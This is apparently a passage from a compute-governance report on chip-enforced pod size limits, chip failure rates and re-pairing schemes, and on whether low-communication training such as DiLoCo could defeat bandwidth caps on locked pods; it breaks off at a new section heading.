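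Enclosures of this kind already protect small security devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. They knew of no public report of a successful attack on any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM product. Even so, they think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A year earlier, Petrie and colleagues had written that it was unclear whether governments could.

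AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a copper wall two centimeters thick would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Some Blackwell GPUs produce up to 1,200 watts. False alarms are another problem. If 0.1% of enclosures reacted by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100, and more if each alarm disabled a whole pod.

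Tamper-evident hardware is simpler and probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some older seals, but doubt that anyone could tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators undetected. Their argument is less reassuring for a fixed set, because an attacker might need to alter less than 1% of the chips.

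Inspectors would also need to examine more chips. If a violator had to alter every chip, checking one would be enough. With 782 altered chips among 100,000, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip, but would still have to recognize the alteration. Cable checks and logs of which chips have communicated also provide useful evidence, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends both.

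Self-tests are much cheaper. Each chip can check its firmware, membership list and connected devices at start-up and at intervals afterward. This should catch accidents and simple alterations, but an altered chip can report a false result, so other chips in the set should test it too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal to an outside authority, with an investigation if the signal stops. O'Gara and colleagues list remote attestation of a whole pod's integrity as an open research question.

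Physical inspection is the most ready of these defenses. Ansari rates it as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. CNAS describes tamper-evident chips as a "promising and relatively feasible next step" and leaves full protection against tampering to later generations. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers will probably be able to circumvent on-chip verification until research makes substantial progress.

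New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding it to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers started in January 2027, chips with the new hardware would displace older ones in frontier development sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

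## Deciding how permanent the pairing should be

If a chip in a permanently locked pod breaks, the owner cannot replace it. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be a particular challenge for fixed sets, because operators of large clusters regularly have to replace failed chips and networking equipment. How much flexibility a pod needs depends partly on how many of its chips will fail permanently.

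### How often chips fail

Meta has published two useful counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. The yearly rate per GPU is therefore

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9.1%

The newer count comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 22.9% of these and faulty GPU computation 7.4%. If each server had eight GPUs, the yearly rate of interruptions from these two causes was about 3.2% per GPU. But the same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many per server. If GPUs caused the same share of those failures,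 the rate would be back at about 9%.

These figures count interruptions, and one bad chip can cause many. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 39,000 memory errors of one type on Delta, a research computing system in Illinois, and a single GPU produced 99% of them.

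### Faults that need a new chip

The pairing is a problem only when someone has to replace a chip, and many faults can be fixed without replacing one. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different figures for the share of training failures that a restart on the same hardware can fix: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Other faults need a device reset, which fixed at least 95% of cases of the most common fault, a slowdown in PCIe links, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

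High rates of automatic recovery can be misleading when evaluating a fixed set. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 89 of 99 recorded failures resolved automatically. But in an ordinary cluster, software can recover by removing a faulty server and moving its work to another, as Meta's does. A fixed set would not allow this if the replacement server belonged to a different pod.

The closest evidence for pods that serve models comes from *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026), which covers 918 NVIDIA GPUs over 18 weeks. Of 5,762 restarts, at least 4,443 appear to have left the GPUs intact. Only three recorded events required a GPU reset, equivalent to about 1% of GPUs per year, and the listed recovery actions include no replacements. But the other 1,319 restarts were ambiguous. If one in fifty of those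 had involved a broken GPU, the rate would be around 9% per year.

None of these sources isolates the replacement rate, so the table shows expected failures per pod per year at three possible rates. The lowest comes from counting each reset in NVIDIA's serving cluster as a dead chip, and the other two come from counting each GPU interruption in Meta's counts as one.

| GPUs in the pod | At 1% per year | At 3.2% per year | At 9.1% per year |
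|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 72 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 128 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 11.6 |

The highest rate probably far overstates how often GPUs need replacing, and 3.2% is a cautious figure for planning. Other parts break too. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that failed switches caused most of the NVLink faults. If the membership list includes switches and CPUs, the owner needs a way to replace those as well.

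### Four ways to deal with a broken chip

The simplest policy is to let the pod shrink as chips fail. The membership list only sets a maximum, so the remaining chips can keep working. The owner does not depend on anyone after the sale, and an attacker gets no new way in, because a removed chip cannot join another pod. However, the pod loses capacity. If 3.2% of its GPUs failed each year, a pod of 72 would have about 65 working after three years, and at 9.1% it would have 54.

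Software can make the loss worse because it often divides a model evenly among a set number of GPUs, so one missing GPU can idle the rest of its group. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) proposes letting a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs, so its output falls only in proportion to the number lost. The method is for training, but serving software could probably do something similar.

Small pods lose chips less often than large ones, but each loss has a greater effect. If a model needs all eight GPUs in a pod, one failure leaves the pod unable to run it. At an annual failure rate of 3.2% per GPU, more than half of such pods would lose at least one GPU within three years.

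The manufacturer could instead include spares in the pod from the start. Ordinary clusters already keep spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports having four spare servers for the 60 in use, and hardware problems almost every week. A fixed set needs more spares than an ordinary cluster because pods cannot share them. At the 3.2% annual failure rate, a pod would need about 12 spares for a 95% chance of still having 72 working GPUs after three years. An operator with 1,000 pods would have to buy 12,000 spares, but would need only about 7,500 if any spare could go to any pod. Each pod would need five spares at a 1% annual rate and about 33 at 9.1%.

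Using spares requires no trust in an outside authority, but an owner might switch them all on and run a pod of 84 from the first day. The easiest solution is to count spares toward the size limit. Alternatively, the chips could allow only 72 active members and admit a spare only after permanently removing another chip from the list, so an owner would gain nothing by removing a healthy one.

A third possibility is to return the whole pod to the manufacturer, which would replace the broken chip and pair the set again. The list stored in the chips would have to be changeable, but only by equipment at the factory. The owner would have to trust the manufacturer with the hardware, and the government would have to trust the manufacturer to guard the equipment and return the right number of chips. If each trip took four weeks, a pod of 72 chips that went back after every failure would be out of service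 for about nine weeks a year. Returns make more sense for a pod of eight, which would need one about every four years.

Re-pairing lets the owner install a new chip on site once an authority approves it. The owner first has to find the faulty chip, which can be slow. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case that took more than eight hours of stress tests. The authority then checks that the replacement is genuine and belongs to no other pod, and signs a new membership list with a higher version number. Each chip in the pod verifies the signature, stores the new list and from then on rejects any list with a lower number. Without that rule, an owner could switch a chip back and forth between two pods and use it to carry data.

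The owner has to do little more than buy the new chip and wait briefly, but this option requires the most trust. Unless the hardware sets a maximum size, anyone who steals the signing key, or pressures the people who hold it, could enlarge pods already in use. Re-pairing would also let someone learning to tamper with chips report the ones they ruined as ordinary failures and receive replacements. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a closely related problem as unsolved, namely how to update governance firmware on a working chip while keeping it resistant to attack.

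A false failure report poses limited danger because the chip the owner removes is no longer on the pod's list. Secretly keeping that chip does not make the pod any larger.

### One pod over three years

Suppose a pod of 72 GPUs permanently loses one GPU every five months, which is close to the 3.2% rate. After three years, seven will have failed. Suppose also that the serving software uses GPUs in groups of eight and that getting an approved replacement takes two weeks.

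| | The pod shrinks | An authority re-pairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Working GPUs after three years | 65 | 72 |
| GPUs in use after three years | 64 | 72 |
| Capacity lost over the three years | About 10% | About 1% |
| Replacement GPUs | 0 | 7 |
| New signed lists | 0 | 7 |

If the pod shrinks, the first failure reduces the GPUs in use from 72 to 64, because the seven left over cannot form a full group. The next six failures do not reduce that number further, because the software can replace each failed GPU with an idle one.

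With re-pairing, the owner installs seven new GPUs and recovers about 220 months of GPU time, roughly what six GPUs would provide over the full three years. An owner who pays for the replacements therefore gains little, and shrinking seems reasonable for a pod of this size. Re-pairing is clearly better for the owner if a warranty covers the new chips or if the failure rate is much higher. At 9.1% a year, a shrinking pod would have only 48 GPUs in full groups by the end of the three years.

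### Four degrees of permanence

The most permanent option is to burn the list into each chip, so that nobody, including the manufacturer, can add a member. However, nobody can then remove a member that should no longer be on the list. An attacker who extracted the private key from a discarded chip could put another device in its place, and the rest of the pod would accept it. A designer could prevent this with additional fuses that can only remove members.

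Re-pairing, which lets an authority change the list of approved chips, avoids these problems, but the list still names every member. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser alternative, the adjustable cap, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with other approved chips, up to a maximum number. A trusted body such as a regulator can raise or lower that number depending on what the owner is allowed to do. The owner can replace a broken chip with any approved chip, without asking anyone. A manufacturer could also sell the same product to a licensed frontier developer and to a company that only serves models.

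The cap has to apply to the whole group of connected chips, because limiting only how many others each chip could contact directly would do little to stop training. In a ring all-reduce, 100,000 chips could average their gradients while each one communicated with only two others. The chips would therefore all have to use the same list of members, as in a fixed set, except that the owner could choose which chips are on it.

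The owner must also not be able to change that list too often. With a cap of 128, an owner who could regroup the chips every hour could train in separate groups, then mix the groups and exchange results at full speed. A minimum period between changes, perhaps several weeks, would make this much less useful. The rule could still allow the owner to replace a few broken chips sooner.

In O'Gara and colleagues' design, the chips periodically check the cap and reduce their communication if an authority has lowered it. But an owner could block the new instruction from reaching the chips. Reductions would be enforceable only if each authorization expired and the chips then returned to a low default cap.

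Scher and Thiergart's version puts the limit in networking equipment and is the only one of the four that works with chips already in use. They estimate it would take less than two years to develop. Its hardware would probably be cheap, but inspectors and physical security would add to the cost. The inspectors would also have to monitor the supply chain for the special cables and switches, in case someone altered them to run faster.

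Repairs are easy with this version because a technician can replace a chip while an inspector or a camera watches. An operator with 1,000 pods of 72 chips would have about six failures a day at the 3.2% annual rate, so cameras would have to monitor most of the replacements.

The same equipment is also easy to remove. Scher and Thiergart compare the risk to the US withdrawal from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. A government that changed its mind about an AI treaty could expel the inspectors and reconnect the chips with ordinary cables. If the forbidden training run took three months, other governments would have only slightly longer to respond.

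| Design | Replacing a broken chip | Who can enlarge the pod | If the authority disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| List burned into the chip | Only with spares paired at the factory | Nobody | The pod works as before |
| List an authority can change | With a new signed list | The authority | The pod works but cannot accept new chips |
| Adjustable cap | With any approved chip | The authority | The cap stays the same, or drops to the default if it expires |
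| Limit in networking equipment | With any chip, under observation | Anyone who can rewire the racks | The owner can remove the limit unobserved |

### The case for permanence and the case for flexibility

The main argument for permanence is that policies can change faster than chips wear out. US rules on selling AI chips to China moved from a bandwidth threshold in 2022 to a performance threshold in 2023, and to case-by-case approval of H200s in 2026. If the limit were adjustable, each new government could loosen it on chips that had already been exported. A burned-in list would also still work if a treaty collapsed, although the owner could then attack the hardware without worrying about inspections.

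A permanent pairing may even appeal to buyers. A company that depends on foreign chips might worry that the seller's government will later tighten the limit or use it as leverage in a trade dispute. If nobody can change the pod, the government can do neither, and the seller cannot demand payment for an upgrade.

The argument against permanence is that the first limits will probably be wrong. If low-communication training improves quickly, for instance, a limit of 1 Mb/s may prove too loose, and permanent hardware would leave no way to lower it. Permanence is therefore not always safer. Flexibility also helps with security flaws. CNAS proposes a security module that would force users to install a corrected version when someone finds a vulnerability.

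Resale is another reason for owners to prefer flexibility. An owner can sell a permanent pod whole or split it into smaller groups, because any subset of its members can still work together. Each group would need its own outside connection with a limiter. But nobody can combine parts of different pods. If two aging pods each had 40 working GPUs, re-pairing would let the owner form one pod of 72 and keep eight spares. Under a permanent list, they would remain two small pods, which may no longer have enough memory for current models. Buyers who anticipate this will pay less for new chips.

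CNAS notes that on-chip restrictions would need a way to track who owns data center chips. Resale makes tracking harder, especially when an owner splits a pod among several buyers. An owner who scraps a chip should have to return or destroy it, because even a broken chip may contain a usable private key.

A chip's useful life limits how much either argument matters. If chips stay useful for frontier development for only three or four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, a mistake in one generation of pods would matter most until the next generation replaced it. Permanence also offers less in the long run because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, an adversary could build its own unrestricted chips over decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing fixed sets alongside more flexible hardware, partly to reduce risk in the near term. A permanent pod could reduce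 that risk even if it did not suit the models of 2035.

A mixed design is probably better than a completely fixed or flexible one. The manufacturer could burn in a maximum pod size and a maximum outside data rate, and let an authority replace members or lower the data rate. Someone who stole the authority's key could change which chips belonged to a pod but could not make the pod larger. The chips could also accept at most one replacement a month, which would be enough for a pod of 72 in almost every year, even at the 9.1% failure rate. For exports to a rival, where the seller cannot inspect the chips, a designer might allow no replacements and rely on shrinking the pod or using spares.

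### Who should control re-pairing

The manufacturer is well placed to approve routine repairs, since it supplies the new chips and keeps the registry of genuine ones. But it has a commercial interest in pleasing its customers, and its government can give it orders. A regulator has less reason to please customers, but its policies may change after an election. It would also need to approve requests quickly, because at the 3.2% annual rate, a million GPUs in pods would generate nearly 90 requests a day.

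Rival governments are unlikely to let any single party approve changes to the pairing alone. They could require several parties to sign each change. If every party had to sign, any one of them could block all repairs in another country, but if only a few had to sign, a group of allies could quietly loosen the limits on their own chips.

Separating repairs from larger changes would help. The manufacturer could approve one-for-one replacements by itself, while changes to the outside data rate would need signatures from every party to the treaty. The parties could also require the manufacturer to publish each authorization in a log they could all check. If the chips accepted only lists that appeared in the log, a secret authorization would not work.

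The authority might also disappear, for instance if the manufacturer went bankrupt or a treaty collapsed. Pods with a signed list would then keep working but gradually shrink. This is milder than the outcome under the offline licensing design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), where losing the regulator would eventually shut down every chip.

An owner who distrusts the authority can refuse all new lists and keep the existing pod, as long as the authorization has no expiry date. An expiry date gives the authority more control, but a political dispute could then interrupt model serving. Buyers could ask for a few paired spares with each pod, which would keep it at full size for some time without anyone's approval.

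## Testing whether slow links are enough to train a model

An outside limit slows a training run only if the pods need to exchange more data than it allows. Researchers have spent several years reducing that need, mostly so that developers can train one model across distant data centers. Their methods, known as low-communication training, would also help someone trying to combine locked pods.

### How pods can train with fewer exchanges

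In ordinary data parallelism, the pods average their gradients after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets them work separately for hundreds of steps. (The name is short for "distributed low-communication".) Every pod starts with the same copy of the model, θ, and trains it on its own share of the text. After 500 steps, for example, pod *i* has a somewhat different copy, θᵢ. The pods then average their changes and apply the result to the copy they all started from:

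θ_new = θ − α · [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_N)] / *N*

Here *N* is the number of pods and α sets the size of the correction. If α is 1, the formula averages the *N* copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of each correction over into the next one. All the pods then repeat the process from θ_new.

A pod's changes have one entry per parameter, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but there are far fewer of them. The pods can save more by compressing the changes. The outside bandwidth that each pod needs is

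bandwidth = (parameters × bits per parameter) / (8 × steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The result is in bytes per second, and the 8 converts bits to bytes. "Parameters" is the size of the model. "Bits per parameter" is how much data a pod sends for each parameter, which is 16 without compression. "Steps between exchanges" is 1 in ordinary training and 500 in the example above. "Seconds per step" is how long a pod takes to process one batch. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 bits, one step between exchanges and 6.2 seconds per step, the formula gives the 131 GB/s from the earlier calculation.

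Like that calculation, the formula assumes that an outside server does the averaging and that the chips keep computing while the data moves. In plain DiLoCo, however, the chips send nothing for hundreds of steps, then stop computing while they send everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes most of the waiting. The pods divide the model into fragments and exchange one at a time, training with the old version of each fragment until the new one arrives a few steps later. This spreads the traffic evenly, which suits a link with a low fixed limit.

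### The first experiments

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips that exchanged their changes to the model every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computing. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It rose by 2.9% when the groups exchanged changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

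Scher and Thiergart based their allowances for better training methods on this result and a few others from 2023 and 2024. OpenDiLoCo repeated the experiment with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. With 125 steps between exchanges, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and with 500 it did worse still. CocktailSGD compressed gradients 117-fold without hurting the result, but only in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. SWARM used pipeline parallelism instead, and kept GPUs busy while training 1-billion-parameter models over 500 Mb/s links.

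No single experiment had achieved both of the 100-fold reductions that Scher and Thiergart assumed, and the models used in the experiments were hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

### Training over the internet

The largest published run of this kind, as of May 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Contributors joined over the internet and could earn rewards for the computing power they supplied. Up to 20 took part at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time.

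To compress its changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest entries from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes for the whole model. The participant added whatever it had not sent to the next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send. The paper's figure of 146-fold compression is correct relative to 32-bit numbers, but the compression is 73-fold relative to the 16-bit numbers in the bandwidth formula.

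The reported link speeds do not quite fit these volumes. The paper gives limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 Mb/s would take nearly two and a half minutes, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. The connections were probably faster, or the limits may have applied to each GPU. This does not affect the formula, which uses only the amount of data and the time between exchanges, and gives 1.7 MB/s for each participant's uploads.

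The finished model was about as good as older models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, behind Llama 2 70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. It was trained on less text than either, and the training data also differed in quality, so these scores don't measure exactly how much the slow links reduced the model's quality.

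INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, did less well. According to Lidin and colleagues, it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups spent 82% of their time computing and exchanged updates only every 100 steps, which Lidin and colleagues note reduces quality. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% of Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text.

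These runs show that training can work over slow links, but they used few chips. INTELLECT-1 had at most 112 GPUs, fewer than one pod of 128. Covenant-72B had about 160 at a time if each participant supplied the minimum. One pod could have trained either model in a similar time without any outside connection. A violator would need to combine dozens or hundreds of pods, each with about as many chips as one of these runs.

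### Google's tests across distant data centers

Google has made more careful comparisons with ordinary training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split the chips into eight groups, which exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data parallelism. Models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters also performed about the same under both methods.

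A small gap in benchmark scores can reflect a larger waste of computing, however. With 26 billion tokens of training, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 points lower with the new method than with ordinary training. Training on ten times as much text raised the ordinary model's score by only 6.7 points, so a gap of 0.7 could mean that about a fifth of the computing was wasted. The gap disappeared in longer runs, and with 1.3 trillion tokens the new method scored 0.4 points higher.

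The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports link speeds of 2 to 5 Gb/s between regions. The run was about as fast as one in a single data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s, or 105 MB/s.

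Two other features of this version of DiLoCo would help a violator. The groups don't wait for one another, so a failure in one does not stop the rest. They can also use different generations of chips, so a smuggler could combine whatever pods were available.

Google used much milder compression than Covenant-72B did. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that sending every change as a 4-bit number raised the model's error by only 0.09%, while using 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B could use 2-bit values because it sent only the largest changes and saved the rest for later.

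The table shows how much each approach reduced communication compared with exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step. The Google row is for the test of 4-bit compression.

| Approach | Parameters | Groups | Fewer exchanges | Smaller exchanges | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500× | none | 500× |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100× | 2× | 200× |
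| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | 30× | 73× | 2,200× |
| Google (2026) | 2 billion | 8 | 24× | 4× | 96× |
| Scher and Thiergart's allowance | 405 billion | 128 | 100× | 100× | 10,000× |

The best large-scale result is still between four and five times short of the 2024 allowance. The reduction has grown only about fourfold since the first DiLoCo experiment, while the models have become nearly 500 times larger. Researchers have mostly made the methods work on bigger models, with more frequent exchanges than in 2023.

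### What is lost as pods multiply

All of these experiments used 20 groups or fewer at a time. With more groups, each one contributes less, because the copies of the model change in different directions and averaging them cancels part of what they have learned. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different groups were almost at right angles. If *N* such changes each have length *R*, their average has length about *R*/√*N*, so with 64 groups the average is about an eighth as long as each change. The team partly corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. Even so, when they went from 8 to 16 groups, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 33.6%, while its text score hardly changed.

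The 2023 experiments had already shown diminishing returns. When Douillard and colleagues increased the number of groups from 8 to 64, they used eight times as much text and computing, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Larger models seem to be affected less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studied how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses those results in a simulator that estimates the losses for much larger runs. Each simulated group has the computing power of up to 16 H100s. The table gives the simulator's estimates for models with 91 billion to 250 billion parameters and 18 or 19 steps between exchanges.

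| Groups training together | Share of computing that is useful | Equivalent number of groups without losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 34 | 37% | 13 |
| 101 | 26% | 26 |
| 625 | 15% | 95 |

By this estimate, 128 groups would do the work of about 30, so training would take roughly four times as long even if bandwidth didn't limit it. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the simulator assumes that seven groups waste 40% of their computing, while Google's eight groups nearly matched ordinary training. Rahman considers most of the assumptions pessimistic, but warns that they extrapolate from results with at most 16 groups to as many as 250 times that number.

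Larger pods help a violator because they leave fewer copies of the model to average. In the simulator, a violator needs 34 pods of 16 GPUs (544 in total) to perform the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations in about two years. The same number of GPUs would fill just over four pods of 128, which would lose much less to averaging.

### When a pod cannot hold the whole model

DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model. This seriously limits Rahman's small groups, because 16 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips can hold at most 160 billion parameters. The groups could match the amount of computing that went into GPT-4, but the model would be too small to make good use of it. It would be only as good as a well-proportioned model trained with about a third of the computing.

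The pods in a fixed set are usually larger. A pod of 128 Rubin GPUs can train a model with up to 2.3 trillion parameters, so the need for each pod to hold a copy of the model does little to stop a violator from training today's models. To train a model too large for one pod, the violator would have to use pipeline parallelism between pods.

If each token's activations take 10 kilobytes, as in Scher and Thiergart's pipeline example, a 1 GB/s link could carry 100,000 tokens per second. That is several times more than each pod-sized group processed when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, so the limit would hardly matter. At 13.1 MB/s, the link could carry about 1,300 tokens per second, which would make training at least 16 times slower without compression. At 1 Mb/s, the speed checked earlier, training would be 34 times slower even if the pods could compress activations 100-fold. Compression also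 reduces quality, and the loss grows with each boundary between pods. Rahman conservatively estimates that this loss would leave only 56% of the computing useful if a model were divided among eight groups.

### A current model at three limits

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is a reasonable example of a large current model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 26 terabytes of memory, so one copy fits in a pod of 128 Rubin GPUs. Suppose a violator has 128 of these pods, or 16,384 GPUs, and each training step takes 10 seconds, similar to the step time Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed for an earlier DeepSeek model.

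With Covenant-72B's settings, each pod would send 0.22 bits per parameter every 30 steps:

(1.6 × 10¹²) × 0.22 / (8 × 30 × 10) ≈ 146 MB/s

The table repeats the calculation for other methods. The slowdown is the bandwidth a method needs divided by the limit, with 1 meaning no slowdown. It cannot exceed 128, because the violator could always train on one pod alone, which would take 128 times as long. The last row combines Covenant-72B's compression with the 500 steps of the first DiLoCo experiment, a combination that none of these runs used.

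| Training method | Data per exchange | Bandwidth needed | Slowdown at 1 GB/s | Slowdown at 13.1 MB/s | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.2 TB | 320 GB/s | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Google's settings (24 steps, 4 bits) | 800 GB | 3.3 GB/s | 3.3 | 128 | 128 |
| Covenant-72B's settings (30 steps, 0.22 bits) | 44 GB | 146 MB/s | 1 | 11 | 128 |
| Covenant-72B's compression with 500 steps | 44 GB | 8.8 MB/s | 1 | 1 | 70 |

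A limit of 1 GB/s per pod, as in the BIS example, would stop only ordinary training. Only the losses that come with combining many copies would slow a violator using Covenant-72B's methods. If those losses are as large as in Rahman's simulator, the run would take about four times as long, far below the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

At 13.1 MB/s, the outcome depends on how rarely the pods can exchange data. With Covenant-72B's settings, training would be 11 times slower, or perhaps 40 times slower after accounting for the losses from averaging. To train at full speed, the pods would need to run about 330 steps between exchanges. The first DiLoCo experiment managed 500 steps with a very small model, but OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 both suggest that quality drops well before that. A cautious designer should assume that a limit this high will fail to prevent training.

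At 1 Mb/s, none of the methods these teams demonstrated would train a model faster than a single pod could. Training with the untested combination would still be 70 times slower than training on unrestricted chips.

These results are sensitive to the assumed step time. Covenant-72B's steps took 40 seconds because each participant had so few GPUs. If the pods in this example processed four times as much text per step, their steps would also take 40 seconds, and they would need a quarter of the bandwidth. The slowdown in the bottom row at 1 Mb/s would then fall from 70 to about 18. Beyond some point, however, training with larger batches uses text and computing less efficiently.

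The calculation favors the violator in how it treats the data sent back to the pods. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded the compressed changes of all the others. With 128 pods, that would be 5.6 terabytes per exchange, so an outside server would have to average the changes first. But each pod selects different entries to send, and together these could cover most of the model. The server would therefore have to compress the average again, which would lose more information. This is a reason to limit incoming data too, even though a strict limit on outgoing data provides most of the restriction.

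A slow link also makes it hard for a pod to recover from failures. The pods can all create the same random starting model from one short number, so they don't need to send the model over the link to begin training. But a pod that loses its copy during training and has no internal backup would need 296 days to download the model again at 1 Mb/s.

Rahman's cost estimates are a separate check on how much bandwidth matters. They give the price of the hardware needed to reach the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations within about two years, using small groups connected at different speeds.

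| Bandwidth per group | Groups | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s (3.8 MB/s) | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s (1.3 MB/s) | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, close to the 13.1 MB/s limit, the cost is about three times that of an ordinary cluster, which a determined developer could accept. At 10 Mb/s, the lowest speed in the table and still ten times faster than 1 Mb/s, the cost is 90 times higher than at 100 Mb/s. The groups are much smaller than a typical pod, so the dollar figures do not apply directly, but they also suggest that a limit begins to deter developers somewhere below 100 Mb/s.

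### Training apart for days at a time

A violator facing a 1 Mb/s limit could keep each pod training its own copy of the model until the exchange finished. For the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, sending 44 gigabytes at 1 Mb/s takes about four days, in which each pod would run about 35,000 training steps. The pods could complete about 22 exchanges in a 90-day run.

The main uncertainty about the design is whether that would work. The larger runs used between 24 and 100 steps between exchanges, and Douillard and colleagues went no further than 2,000 with their small model. The violator's 35,000 steps would be far more than any of these. But the run with 2,000 steps made only 32 exchanges in total, not many more than the violator's 22. If what matters is the fraction of the run between exchanges, the violator's plan is much closer to what they tried.

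Rahman's simulator includes a formula for the loss from rare exchanges. The share of computing that remains useful is

1 − *a* · log₁₀(*H*)

where *H* is the number of steps between exchanges and *a* is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At 50 steps, this gives 92%. At 35,000 steps, it gives 77%, which would mean that the pods lose less than a quarter of their computing to exchanging every four days. The formula was not meant for such an extreme case, and the cheapest configurations that Rahman lists never go beyond 61 steps. It would be unwise to trust the 77%, but it shows that existing models of low-communication training do not rule the plan out.

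The 100-fold target can be met only if such methods help very little. For 128 pods to be 100 times slower than 128 unrestricted groups, they must together do no more than 1.28 times the work of a single pod. If merging their copies every four days made them as useful as ten pods, the slowdown would be only about 13-fold. For the example model, 1 Mb/s would therefore probably cause a large delay, but nobody can yet promise a 100-fold one.

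Other methods could make slow exchanges more useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing, some of it done while the chips compute, mainly to reduce waiting and tolerate failed links. Its developers tested it on models with up to a billion parameters. It would still have to send information about the whole model, so it alone does not make 1 Mb/s enough.

### The dispute over distributed training

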